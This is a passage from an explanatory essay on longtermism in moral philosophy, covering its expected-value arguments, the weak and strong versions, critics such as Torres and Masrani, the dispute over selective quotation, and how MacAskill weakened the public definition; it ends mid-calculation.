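# How longtermists have replied to their critics, and whether the weaker versions answer or concede the criticism

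## What longtermism claims, what critics object to, and how to judge a reply

Longtermism is a family of views in moral philosophy that treat improving the far future as a moral priority. Most calls for long-term thinking, such as those about the climate, concern the coming decades or perhaps the next century. In *Essays on Longtermism*, which has both supporters and critics among its contributors, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) say that longtermists look thousands or even millions of years ahead.

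The philosopher William MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017, and it spread through effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, calls the movement "a programme for rationalising charitable giving". Effective altruists began by arguing that a child in another country counts as much as a child next door. Longtermism extends the same impartiality to people distant in time, as Steele (2022) explains in *'Longtermism'*. The idea reached the headlines in 2022, when MacAskill published a book about it in August and the company of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent financial backer of effective altruism, collapsed in November.

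### Three premises and some arithmetic

The case for longtermism has three premises: people who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now, there may be vast numbers of them, and people today can affect how their lives go. MacAskill had spent years raising money for malaria nets and deworming medicine. He wrote in a 2022 newspaper essay that the thought of helping unknown future people "initially left me cold", but that he gradually came to accept these ideas.

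The premise of equal weight forbids discounting well-being merely because it comes later. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, offer a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now. They think it is clear that you should save the two. The argument needs this premise because, with a constant population and a discount of 1 per cent a year, everything after the first century, out to infinity, would carry only a little over a third of the total value.

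The claim about numbers uses expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. A lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper of 2019, do the same sum for people. They suppose a 1 per cent chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so:

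10⁷ centuries × 10¹⁰ people per century = 10¹⁷ people

10¹⁷ people × 0.01 = 10¹⁵ expected people

That is a quadrillion, or roughly 100,000 future people for each person alive today. The figure is not a forecast, because one enormous possibility outweighs all the small ones, and the total would still be 10¹⁵ even if the other 99 per cent of the probability fell on extinction next year.

A long future bears on a choice only if the choice makes some difference to it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore split the difference in expected value between two actions into a near part and a far part:

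difference = t·ΔS + (T − t)·ΔL

Here t is the length of the near future and T is the length of the whole future. ΔS is the average difference the choice makes per year in the near future, and ΔL is the average difference per year after that. If the near future is 100 years, a 1 per cent chance of a billion years is ten million years in expectation, or 100,000 times as long. An action aimed at the far future then has the larger expected effect if its average effect per year is more than one hundred-thousandth of the best near-term action's.

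That is a low bar, but an action could still miss it, since effects may fade as the years pass. Greaves and MacAskill call this possibility "washing out", and in 2019 they regarded it as the most serious objection to their view. Their answer is to look for states of the world that persist once they begin. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley picture a golf ball on a windy green. The gusts push it about until it drops into a hole, and there it stays. Human extinction is a hole of that kind, which is why longtermists talk so much about existential risk: the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. (A global catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster that kills a large share of the people alive, whether or not humanity recovers.)

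Two years later, in a revision of the same paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimated the cost-effectiveness of the options. Their benchmark was malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compared this with three ways of reducing existential risk, using three estimates of the expected number of future people. The smallest estimate excludes space settlement and conscious machines. The entries are expected lives, or their equivalent in value, per $100 spent.

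| Expected future people | Asteroid detection | Pandemic preparedness | AI safety | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.025 |

On the two larger estimates of the future's size, all three interventions beat bed nets. On the smallest, only AI safety does, by a factor of 4,000, while asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness do worse than nets. The AI figures come from judgement. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates. So on a cautious estimate of the future's size, the case for preferring these interventions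 to nets depends on guesses about a single technology.

The figures in the asteroid and pandemic columns also depend on a moral assumption, because nearly all the lives they count would otherwise never begin. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, so adding happy people is not in itself a gain. Holders of this view care, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it, "about making lives good but not about making good lives". They can still think extinction terrible for the people it kills, but they do not count the quadrillion lives that would never begin as part of the loss.

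### Weak and strong, best and required

Weak longtermism, which MacAskill calls simply "longtermism", is the view that positively influencing the far future is one key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today.

For example, a weak longtermist can give some of a budget to pandemic defence and most of it to malaria nets. A strong longtermist with the same budget looks first at what each grant does for the far future and treats short-run effects as, in the words of the 2019 paper, "little more than tie-breakers".

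Strong longtermism also has an axiological form, about which options are best, and a deontic form, about which options we ought to choose. An option can be best without being obligatory. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley describe a child whose football has landed in a shallow pond. Wading in to get it might do more good than the ruined clothes do harm, yet you could reasonably say that nobody is obliged to do it. If the child herself is drowning, you are obliged to go in. They hold that the best action is required when it is far better than the alternatives and involves comparatively little sacrifice, and that helping the far future is more like saving the drowning child than fetching the football.

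Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, resists that step with another case. A philanthropist can either save ten patients who will otherwise certainly die or halve a one-in-a-million risk of death faced by each of a hundred million people. Halving the risk saves fifty people in expectation, forty more than treating the patients. But each of the hundred million gains only a one-in-two-million chance of rescue, and on the moral theories that Curran finds plausible, claims this weak do not together outweigh a claim to be saved from certain death. A critic of this sort can therefore accept the arithmetic and still deny the obligation.

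### What the critics object to

The quarrel has outlived the headlines of 2022. In September 2026 Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* granted that effective altruism in its simplest form is good advice. It then dismissed the popular versions of effective altruism, longtermism and the allied "rationalist" subculture as a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas. Six complaints recur in the literature:

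- Neglect of the present poor: longtermists put speculative future threats ahead of poverty, global health and climate change, the rival causes that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) names. The essay *against longtermism*, from 2020, warned that anyone willing to fiddle with the numbers could use the reasoning to defund any charity whatever.
- Extreme demands on the present: the logic might call for 80 per cent of world output to go to the far future, an implication that Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, expect some people to treat as a refutation. *Eigenism* (2026), which bases moral concern on connectedness, denies that we must "bleed the present dry" for strangers in the deep future.
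- Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs: by expected value, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives is a thousand times better than saving a thousand lives for certain. Philosophers call the readiness to take such bets fanaticism.
- Unpredictability: the far-future effects of what we do may be so hard to foresee that near-term effects decide the matter after all, the worry that Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, sets out to model.
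- Licence for harmful means: with enough future value at stake, an atrocity today could look like a bargain. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) presses a version of this against utilitarians in AI companies, who might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful machines. Its main target is utilitarianism, and it treats longtermism as an offshoot.
- Rule by a small elite: a handful of philosophers, donors and technologists settle a question that belongs to everyone. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, adds a complaint about effective altruists in particular: their ties to AI companies are too tight, and they are too willing to let AI inherit the future.

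These complaints have different targets. The worry about extreme demands applies mainly to strong longtermism, and someone who holds only the weak view can share it. The worry about elites is about who holds power, and it would remain even if every premise of the argument were true.

### Answering and conceding

Defenders can reply in six ways. They can show that they do not hold the claim under attack, rebut the criticism, or replace the claim with a weaker one. They can also keep the conclusion but give a different reason for it, rename their view, or change their conduct.

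Whichever they choose, how much the reply achieves depends on whether the criticism still applies to the position they now hold, and whether the movement's priorities in grants, hiring and career advice are still based on the position they held before.

Suppose a town council says it plans to close the swimming pool because hardly anyone uses it. A resident objects that the pool is packed every Saturday. The council might reply with ticket counts showing that the Saturday crowd is one club of thirty people and that the pool is nearly empty the rest of the week. That would answer the objection, because the council could keep both its claim and its reason for closing the pool.

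Or a councillor might say, "We only meant that the pool is quieter than it used to be." This may well be true, and a full Saturday doesn't disprove it. But the councillor has conceded that "hardly anyone" was wrong, and a quieter pool may need only shorter hours and repainting rather than closure. Trimming the hours would be consistent with that concession, but a plan to close the pool would still depend on the claim the councillor has given up.

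Conceding a criticism is no disgrace, because people who drop a bad claim hold better views than before. Their critics can fairly expect them to change their plans only where those plans depended on that claim.

The evidence needed to judge a longtermist reply depends on the kind of reply. If longtermists say a critic has misread them, we need to check both their texts and grant-makers' budgets, because a critic can misquote a philosopher and still describe a grant-maker accurately. If they rebut the criticism, they keep the original claim and may go on basing priorities on it, so we need only judge whether the rebuttal is sound. If they retreat to a weaker claim, we also need to check whether it supports the same priorities. The claim that the far future is "one key priority" avoids the objection about extreme demands, but it doesn't imply that a donor should prefer AI safety to malaria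 nets. Donors who keep that ranking need the strong claim or some other argument for it. Critics who suspect them of relying on the strong claim in private call this a motte-and-bailey, which means defending an easy claim when challenged while relying on a bolder one the rest of the time.

Longtermists can answer some objections by giving a different reason for the same work. Pandemic defence, for example, protects people alive now, and a funder who supports it for that reason doesn't need to count quadrillions of future people. Objections to far-future reasoning then no longer apply, provided the interests of living people justify the same projects and the same scale of spending. A new name by itself changes neither the argument nor the budget. Changes of conduct, such as stricter rules on conflicts of interest or a wider group of people deciding on grants, can largely answer the complaint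 about elites, but they don't address the complaint about tiny probabilities.

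## The reply that critics misquote and misread longtermist texts

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who had once published a book defending longtermism, turned against it in two long essays in 2021, some copies of which carry the earlier byline Phil Torres. The first was *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs. The second, *Against longtermism*, published in Aeon (and different from the 2020 essay of the same name), called longtermism quite possibly "the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

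Avital Balwit, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. She thinks the essays make longtermism look monstrous partly by cutting the qualifiers out of quotations. Torres, in *A Harmful Idea*, then reprinted much of her reply with a rebuttal after nearly every paragraph. (Torres also thinks that the mild definition Balwit starts from hides a stronger one, which is a separate charge.)

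Torres begins the rebuttal by pointing out that Balwit worked for Nick Bostrom, who founded the institute and wrote most of the disputed passages. That connection is worth knowing, but it doesn't affect whether Torres quoted the passages fairly, which readers can check against the published texts.

### "Priority number one, two, three and four"

In Current Affairs, Torres wrote that within "Bostrom's longtermist framework" priorities one to four should all be to reduce existential risk. Torres was quoting a 2003 paper by Bostrom but left out the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Torres also used an ellipsis to cut the word "consequently", which showed that Bostrom was drawing an inference from a premise.

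The omission matters because readers of the trimmed quotation can't tell that Bostrom considers a different ranking in the same paper, for people who reject the premise. Suppose you hold a person-affecting view and doubt that anyone now alive will live to see space settled. Extinction would then take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. Bostrom puts a loss of that size in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and concludes that reducing existential risk would be very important but would not dominate everything else. He then complicates this by allowing a small chance that some living people survive long enough to benefit enormously, in which case developing technology faster competes with safety as a priority.

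So Balwit is right about the sentence. Her further claim, that Bostrom was exploring a view he doesn't hold since he isn't even a consequentialist, is weaker. Bostrom also argued in the 2003 paper that utilitarians are not the only people who should mind losing a vast future. A year earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002), he had said in his own voice that reducing such risks should arguably be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. He proposed a rule called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. He called it a rule of thumb and granted that there are other moral objectives. But he also warned that moral effort tends to be wasted on "feel-good projects", and he didn't restrict that warning to utilitarians.

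Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian and an advocate of effective altruism, also read Bostrom this way. In a 2015 book, he objected that it was "harsh language" to describe gifts to the global poor as feel-good projects on which people fritter resources away. The fuller passage that Torres reproduces from Singer is conditional, however: *if* existential safety does many orders of magnitude more good than the alternatives, we would do well to concentrate on it. Bostrom plainly considered that condition a real possibility.

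With the missing words restored, the instruction applies to one kind of utilitarian rather than to everybody. This weakens the objection that Bostrom puts existential risk far ahead of poverty, but doesn't fully answer it, because he says something similar elsewhere.

### "Mere ripples"

In the second passage, from the 2002 paper, Bostrom lists dangers humanity has survived, including earthquakes, Chernobyl, both world wars, smallpox, the black plague and AIDS. He argues that people learned to cope with such dangers by trial and error, which is no use against a disaster that nobody survives. He then writes that, for humanity taken together, the very worst of them were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

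Torres quoted this passage almost in full, including the concession that such events are tragic for the people they affect. The wording is mostly accurate, though Torres added the Holocaust in brackets after the world wars, and Bostrom's list doesn't name it.

The surrounding text helps Bostrom in one place and hurts him in another. He classes these disasters as "endurable" risks, meaning those that humanity can recover from, and immediately adds that endurable doesn't mean acceptable or not very serious. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be "extremely horrible" and still count as endurable. But right after the ripples metaphor, in a sentence that Torres left out, Bostrom says that these catastrophes haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. This is worse than the metaphor, because even a reader who agrees that the Second World War did not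 settle the fate of the species may be appalled by the claim that it barely changed the total of human misery. A critic who was editing the passage to make Bostrom look bad would have kept that sentence. A version published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) repeats the metaphor but moves directly to the novelty of existential risks, without the remark about totals.

Torres paired the ripples with a line from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which describes a collapse of civilisation that humanity might recover from as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Balwit can fairly object that Torres omitted the next line, where Bostrom says that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes", meaning both the collapse and an existential catastrophe. Torres answers that the notion of "unimaginably bad" does "virtually zero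 work" in Bostrom's thought, whereas existential risk and Maxipok influence it greatly. This reply has some merit, because calling a disaster unimaginably bad does little for its victims if it never changes what anyone funds.

But the essay went well beyond the quotations when it applied both phrases to climate change and concluded that, on this way of thinking, "we shouldn't be too concerned" even if billions of people died, so long as enough of civilisation survived. Bostrom doesn't say this. A surgeon who treats a severed artery before a broken leg still thinks the leg needs treatment. The ranking does imply that climate change gets lower priority when resources are limited, and critics can object to that without claiming that longtermists are unconcerned about it. Balwit largely concedes the lower priority. She says that longtermists direct fewer resources to climate change than to biosecurity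 or AI safety, in part because others already spend so much on it.

Balwit and Torres each exaggerate what the other said about climate change. Balwit accuses Torres of treating the refusal to call climate change an existential risk as "not caring about it at all". Torres objects that the essays never say so. They don't use those words, but in Current Affairs Torres did summarize Bostrom's position as holding that everything other than existential risk is "smaller fish not worth frying". That essay also opens with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of this research, who had said that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Two paragraphs later, after arguing that a runaway scenario is unlikely, Torres asks why Tallinn thinks climate change isn't an existential risk, without mentioning Tallinn's condition.

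### Lives in rich and poor countries

The third passage, which has caused the most anger, comes from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead asks the reader to imagine curing a child's blindness. The child benefits first, but so do the parents, the school and later the child's employers and colleagues, who affect others in turn. Beckstead calls these indirect benefits ripple effects, and suggests that over a long enough future they may far exceed the benefit to the child.

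He then applies the idea to saving lives, reasoning that a life saved in a rich country may have larger ripple effects because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. By ordinary humanitarian standards, he says, saving a life is about equally important in rich and poor countries. But he writes that he now finds it "more plausible" that rescuing someone in a rich country matters substantially more, "other things being equal".

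Balwit calls Torres's use of this passage "a particularly egregious example of selective quotation". It's an odd choice of example, because Current Affairs printed the whole passage, including the final "other things being equal". But Torres misstated the passage when introducing it, writing that Beckstead claims that "we should actually care more about people in rich countries than poor countries". Beckstead's claim is about the side effects of saving someone. He says at the outset that by "important" he means only good and bad consequences for the world, sets aside questions of justice and special obligation, and admits he is not very confident in his thesis.

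Other things are also far from equal. Suppose saving a life in a rich country costs $1 million. At $4,000 a life, malaria nets would save 250 people in a poor country for the same money. To prefer saving the one person in the rich country, a donor who cared only about the far future would have to believe that saving that person does more than 250 times as much for the far future as saving each of the others. Beckstead says nothing that would support such a ratio.

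Balwit also says that the passage "doesn't have clear practical consequences", but the context counts against this. Beckstead put the passage under a heading about why his question is practically significant. Just before it, he says he now ranks preventing the suffering of farm animals much lower against other causes than he used to, because he thinks it does little to shape the far future. He then gives the comparison of rich and poor countries as "another example" of what changes if his argument works.

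So the full text refutes the charge that Beckstead values rich people more than poor people. It only softens the charge about priorities, since his argument protects the poor largely because they are cheap to help. Torres argues in the rebuttal that if a theory implied that we should kill babies, and only contingent facts stood in the way, we would think the theory had gone wrong whatever it recommended in practice. The comparison is lurid, but a defender needs to answer it, and saying that "other things aren't equal" doesn't do so. A better answer would be that doctors and governments already weigh indirect effects, as when hospitals vaccinate their own nurses first in an epidemic, and that few people think this insults the patients. It is much less clear whether that reasoning carries over from nurses to whole nations.

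Torres also tried to show that others shared Beckstead's view, but the quotation given as evidence doesn't support this. The essay says that Hilary Greaves had "explicitly endorsed this view" in a 2020 interview. In the quoted passage, Greaves says that there is a clear place for moving resources from the affluent West to the global poor, but that longtermist thought suggests "something else may be better still". She doesn't say that this something else is saving people in rich countries, and it could as easily be pandemic defence.

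Torres wrote that critics might say longtermism supports "what Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy". Balwit reported this as a claim that longtermism supports white supremacy and left out Ansley's name, which is the kind of omission she complains of. The name indicates that the term is used in an academic sense, for a system in which white people benefit from, and keep up, privileges inherited from colonialism, whether or not anyone believes in racial superiority.

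The same argument had taken place months earlier in the comments on Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a reply to a short book by Torres. One commenter, a co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objected that most people hear the everyday meaning, and that even in the academic sense the accusation needs very strong evidence. A few sentences from one thesis hardly meet that standard. Beckstead's conduct is also evidence against the accusation, since according to Balwit he gave thousands of dollars to global poverty work as a graduate student living on about $20,000 a year.

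### When exploring a theory becomes advocating it

Balwit also has a general defence, which would cover passages that neither of them mentions. She says that Torres takes statements from academic philosophy and judges them as though they were advice for everyday action or policy. Nobody treats the rest of philosophy like that, she jokes, or we would worry about letting professors near trolleys. (In the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment, you can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one.)

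This reply is right when the quoted passage is a genuine conditional. A philosopher may write "if promises never bind us, you can skip your sister's wedding to watch football" to show that promises do bind us, since the conclusion is a reason to reject the premise. Quoting the conclusion alone would reverse the philosopher's position.

But people also use conditionals to give advice. A doctor who says you should stop smoking if you want to reach seventy is telling you to stop, because she knows you want to reach seventy. Whether a writer's conditional is also advice depends on whether the writer asserts the premise or argues that the conclusion holds on nearly any premise the reader is likely to accept.

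By that standard Greaves and MacAskill are advocates. Balwit says that Torres left out their framing, in which they first work through versions of total utilitarianism and only later relax the assumption. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, so it counts every additional happy life as a gain. But they relax the assumption to show that strong longtermism follows from "a much broader set of empirical, moral and decision-theoretic views", so the missing context makes their claim wider. They also write that "we believe that strong longtermism is of the utmost importance" and that much of what society prioritises would change if society adopted the views they defend. Beckstead is more tentative, but he too wants readers to take the thesis more seriously than they do.

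Two of the defenders' replies can conflict. Balwit responds to an ugly quotation by saying that the conclusion was meant for utilitarians, while Belfield responds to the complaint that longtermism is merely utilitarianism by saying that people with many different ethical views can endorse it. Each reply can be true of a particular sentence, but defenders can't excuse a ranking as meant only for utilitarians and then recommend it to everyone else.

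Torres has a matching difficulty. The rebuttal insists that its target is a view and not the people who articulate it. Yet Current Affairs pictures Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other makes it very slightly more likely that 10¹⁴ future people will exist. Torres says they would "have to flip a coin", and the arithmetic behind this is theirs: a reduction in extinction risk of one millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, and

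10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴ people = 10⁶ people

Their axiological claim therefore implies that the two options are equally good. But their deontic claim applies only when one option is far better, so it doesn't apply here. Torres read the claim about value as a claim about duty, but they could consistently add that we owe more to people who already exist, and so press the first button.

It also matters who publishes an argument and who funds it. Torres compares the study of existential risk to climatology, as a field with "an integral activist component", and cites $46.1 billion in funding committed to effective altruist causes. MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview from the year of his thesis, introduces Beckstead as a former director of research at the charity pledge group Giving What We Can, a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a new research fellow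 at Bostrom's institute. According to Current Affairs, he later oversaw tens of millions of dollars in funding for that institute.

Even so, funding a thesis doesn't commit a funder to every paragraph in it. It is fair to treat a conditional claim as policy once money or people start to move in the direction it recommends. This has happened with Bostrom's ranking of existential risk, since Balwit herself says that many longtermist researchers encourage people to work on existential risks rather than smaller ones. But Torres names no fund that acted on Beckstead's comparison by ceasing to save lives in poor countries in order to save them in rich ones. The defence that the texts were only exploring ideas therefore works for Beckstead's most notorious sentence but not for Bostrom's, although Torres treated the two as equally damning.

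### Old texts and the TESCREAL label

Unlike Balwit, Belfield conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but he argued that newer versions of longtermism escape them. His best example is the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a category called "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses its chance to develop into "posthumanity". Torres points out that if people lived well for another 800 million years at roughly our level of technology, and then died out as the oceans evaporated, this would count as an existential catastrophe.

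Belfield replies that Toby Ord, in the 2020 book *The Precipice*, defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential and proposes a "Long Reflection" in which humanity decides what to do with that potential. If people then chose to stay human and stay on Earth, longtermists need not count that as a loss. This is a real change, and it answers the objection for anyone who adopts Ord's version. Anyone who relies on it as a reply also concedes that Torres read Bostrom correctly. Critics who quote superseded texts should give the dates, and Torres, who in the same essay quotes a 2019 line about setting aside the first hundred years, didn't always do so.

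In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that these movements form a single bundle with roots in eugenics and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. When Torres first tied longtermism to transhumanism in 2021, Balwit and Belfield replied that longtermism requires neither transhumanism nor the settlement of space, even if some longtermists favour both.

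The label makes it easy to confuse where longtermist ideas came from with what a particular longtermist believes, and claims about the two need different evidence. Bostrom's work does have transhumanist roots. He defined a whole class of existential risks by reference to posthumanity, and his references include a *Transhumanist FAQ* that he helped to write. But someone who came to longtermism through malaria nets and worries about pandemics may not have inherited any of this. The grouping can be debated source by source as a history of certain ideas and donors, but using it to describe a particular longtermist's views misrepresents anyone who rejects the other six items. Finding out who rejects them requires reading what each person wrote.

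### Torres in 2025 and 2026

Torres's criticism has not softened. In December 2025 Torres published a long post titled *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult*. Torres (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, followed in September 2026. At the time, the AI company Anthropic seemed about to sell shares to the public. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects the sale to send billions of dollars to the movement.

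In the exchange with Balwit, Torres claimed to be criticising "an idea not the actions of particular people", but the 2026 article opens with such actions. It says that MacAskill encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried, now serving a 25-year prison sentence, to get rich so that he could give the money away. It accuses MacAskill and others of spreading a false story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, while he had a $35 million penthouse. It also attacks the Centre for Effective Altruism's umbrella body for buying an Oxfordshire estate for $18.5 million.

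Balwit's reply can't answer charges like these, which have to be settled with emails and accounts. Restoring a qualifier to a quotation doesn't show whether MacAskill knew about the penthouse, or whether the estate was a sensible place to hold conferences. They also don't affect the older dispute over misquotation, because Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians" whether or not the charges are true.

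## How the public definition became weaker

Torres thought the mild definition of longtermism at the start of Balwit's reply hid a stronger one. The stronger definition did come first. William MacAskill recorded the change in a July 2019 post, edited in November 2021, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

### From "the most important" to "a key priority"

MacAskill's post explains that before 2017, people who worried about the long-run future usually described themselves as interested in reducing existential risk. The phrase was clumsy and didn't quite fit, because you might fear extinction only for the sake of people alive now, or you might care about the year 10,000 and think that better political institutions would improve it more than any defence against extinction. In October 2017 MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" for what people now call strong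 longtermism, the view that the value of what we do today depends most on how it affects the very long-run future.

In the 2019 post he separated three views. "Longtermism" would now mean being particularly concerned that the long run goes well. The view that long-run outcomes should concern us most, previously called just "longtermism", would be called "strong longtermism", and the view that they are of overwhelming importance would be called "very strong longtermism".

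His reasons were mostly about how people would receive the definition. He guessed that most people, including policymakers and business leaders, would find the mild view attractive, whereas even supporters of the strong view find it counterintuitive. He expected "a lot of pushback" if "longtermism" stood for the strong view. He also thought longtermists would get most of what they wanted if the public came to see the long run as one important priority. He pointed out that environmentalists say protecting the environment is important, not that it is always the most important thing. When he tried to think of movements that put one thing above everything else, he came up with totalitarian Marxism and fascism.

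He also wanted a definition to cite "if people are grossly misrepresenting the position". People still confused effective altruism with utilitarianism, and he wished the movement had settled on a definition much earlier. He added that if the new definition proved unhelpful, "we can quietly drop it".

None of this is an argument that the strong view is false. Two months later, MacAskill and Hilary Greaves released a working paper arguing for it. So in 2019 MacAskill changed the meaning of "longtermism" but still defended the strong claim, under the name "strong longtermism".

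The 2019 change came before the well-known attacks, so it can't have been a retreat from them. Vaden Masrani's essay appeared at the end of 2020, Torres's two essays in the second half of 2021, and the bad headlines in 2022. MacAskill was preparing for criticism rather than reacting to it. The November 2021 edit came after Torres's essays, but MacAskill says only that he settled on the new wording "after many discussions".

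That edit weakened the definition again. The 2019 version had three parts: people who live in the future matter just as much, morally, as people alive today; society currently privileges the present; and we should act to correct that. Several readers thought the first part was too strong. MacAskill explained that he meant only that a world would be exactly as good if its people were moved around in time and everyone's well-being stayed the same. You can accept this and still save your own child before two strangers, or spend $10 on a cinema ticket when the money would do more good buying bed nets.

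He rejected a definition that said only that future people matter to some degree. Economists, he noted, typically discount future well-being by about 1.5 per cent a year. On that view, people a billion years from now do matter, but so little that nothing beyond a few centuries affects any decision. He wanted a definition that excluded this view.

The 2021 edit dropped the claim about equal moral weight. Longtermists now only had to believe that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, while strong longtermists had to believe it is *the* key priority. MacAskill adopted this wording in his 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*.

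### The sentence about the first thousand years

For their 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill needed something more exact than the 2017 definition, which has a technical flaw that MacAskill describes in his post. Suppose every charity you could support would do 1,000 units of good in the far future, but some would do one unit this year and others ten. Nearly all the value of your gift would lie in the far future, yet you should choose by this year's results. Greaves and MacAskill therefore compared options with one another. They claimed that in a wide class of decisions, the best option overall is one of the few with the best expected effects on the very long run.

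"The Case for Strong Longtermism" originally said that, in evaluating actions, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" all the effects of the first 100, or even 1,000, years, and it called short-run effects little more than tie-breakers. The June 2021 revision changed this passage, along with much else.

| | 2019 text | 2021 text |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | A wide class | The most important ones people face today |
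| Start of the far future | 100 or even 1,000 years from now | About 100 years from now |
| Role of near-term effects | Often ignore at first, then use as tie-breakers | Set aside at first when looking for near-best options |
| Main doubts | Effects may wash out | Cost-effectiveness figures, cluelessness, fanaticism |

(Cluelessness is the worry that we can't tell whether the long-run effects of what we do are good or bad.)

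The Global Priorities Institute (2021), the Oxford centre that published both versions, listed the revised definition and the new sections on cluelessness and fanaticism among the main changes. It didn't mention that the introduction no longer included the sentence about ignoring a thousand years.

The new version keeps the reasoning behind that sentence. Imagine three grants. The first brings 1,000 units of benefit in the far future and none this century, the second brings 995 and 10, and the third brings none in the far future and 10 this century. Both versions of the paper rule out the third grant first. Near-term effects then decide between the other two, and the second wins by 1,005 to 1,000. In the new version, Greaves and MacAskill write that one can find the near-best options "by focussing in the first instance only on far-future effects". They add that their claims are only comparative,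 and that they don't think the benefits available in the near future are small in absolute terms.

The scope of the claim narrowed more than its logic changed. Malde (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, thinks the new definition works much like the old one, and suspects that Greaves and MacAskill dropped "wide class" because "wide" is so vague. But in their 2019 paper, they argued that the claim probably held for many decisions, including ones that have nothing to do with spending money. In 2021 they defended it for a society's spending, an individual's spending and the choice of a career, and said that these cases were enough to establish strong longtermism even if the claim held nowhere else. They now called it "possible, but far from obvious" that the claim extends to having a child or to ordinary government policy. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*,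 published by the same institute that month, argued that the scope may be narrower than many longtermists suppose.

### Masrani's attack on the 2019 text

Masrani, who co-hosts the podcast *Increments*, took the earlier text's passage about the first thousand years to mean that we may treat people however we like during that time, provided we don't believe we are adding to existential risk. He argued that because the present keeps moving, there will always be another thousand years to ignore.

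In his first charge, Masrani misreads the sentence he quotes. You have no reason to expect the far future to go better or worse if you are cruel to a waiter than if you are kind, so the two options tie on far-future effects, and the near-term effects count against cruelty. But the 2019 text does imply that near-term suffering will hardly ever outweigh a large expected benefit in the far future. Masrani is right about that, and people can reasonably find it repugnant.

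It also leaves open what to do when harming people now would help the far future. In the central calculation of the 2021 text, Greaves and MacAskill count only the far-future benefits that we can get "without net near-future harm", and claim that even these are many times larger than the best near-term benefits. In a footnote, they consider whether their view would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-run results. They think not, because prohibitions on serious wrongs may be absolute or close to it, and because in almost all cases some other option would do about as much long-term good without the atrocity. The second reason depends on the facts, so a critic who wants a guarantee against such harms has to rely on the first, which comes from ordinary morality rather than longtermism.

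Longtermists have a better answer to the argument about the ever-receding future. Strong longtermism is a claim about decisions people face today, when hardly anyone spends money on the very long run. In another footnote Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure it would still be true if 10 per cent of world output already went to the best long-term projects. On that account the priority isn't permanent, and a later generation that had done enough could turn back to its own problems, though Greaves and MacAskill don't say how much would be enough.

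Masrani's complaint about the numbers is harder to dismiss. The 2019 paper imagines a philanthropist called Shivani with $10,000 to give. It supposes that there are a quadrillion people to come and that $1 billion of AI safety work would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. Shivani's gift is one hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so:

10¹⁵ people × 10⁻⁵ (cut in risk) × 10⁻⁵ (Shivani's share) = 10⁵ lives

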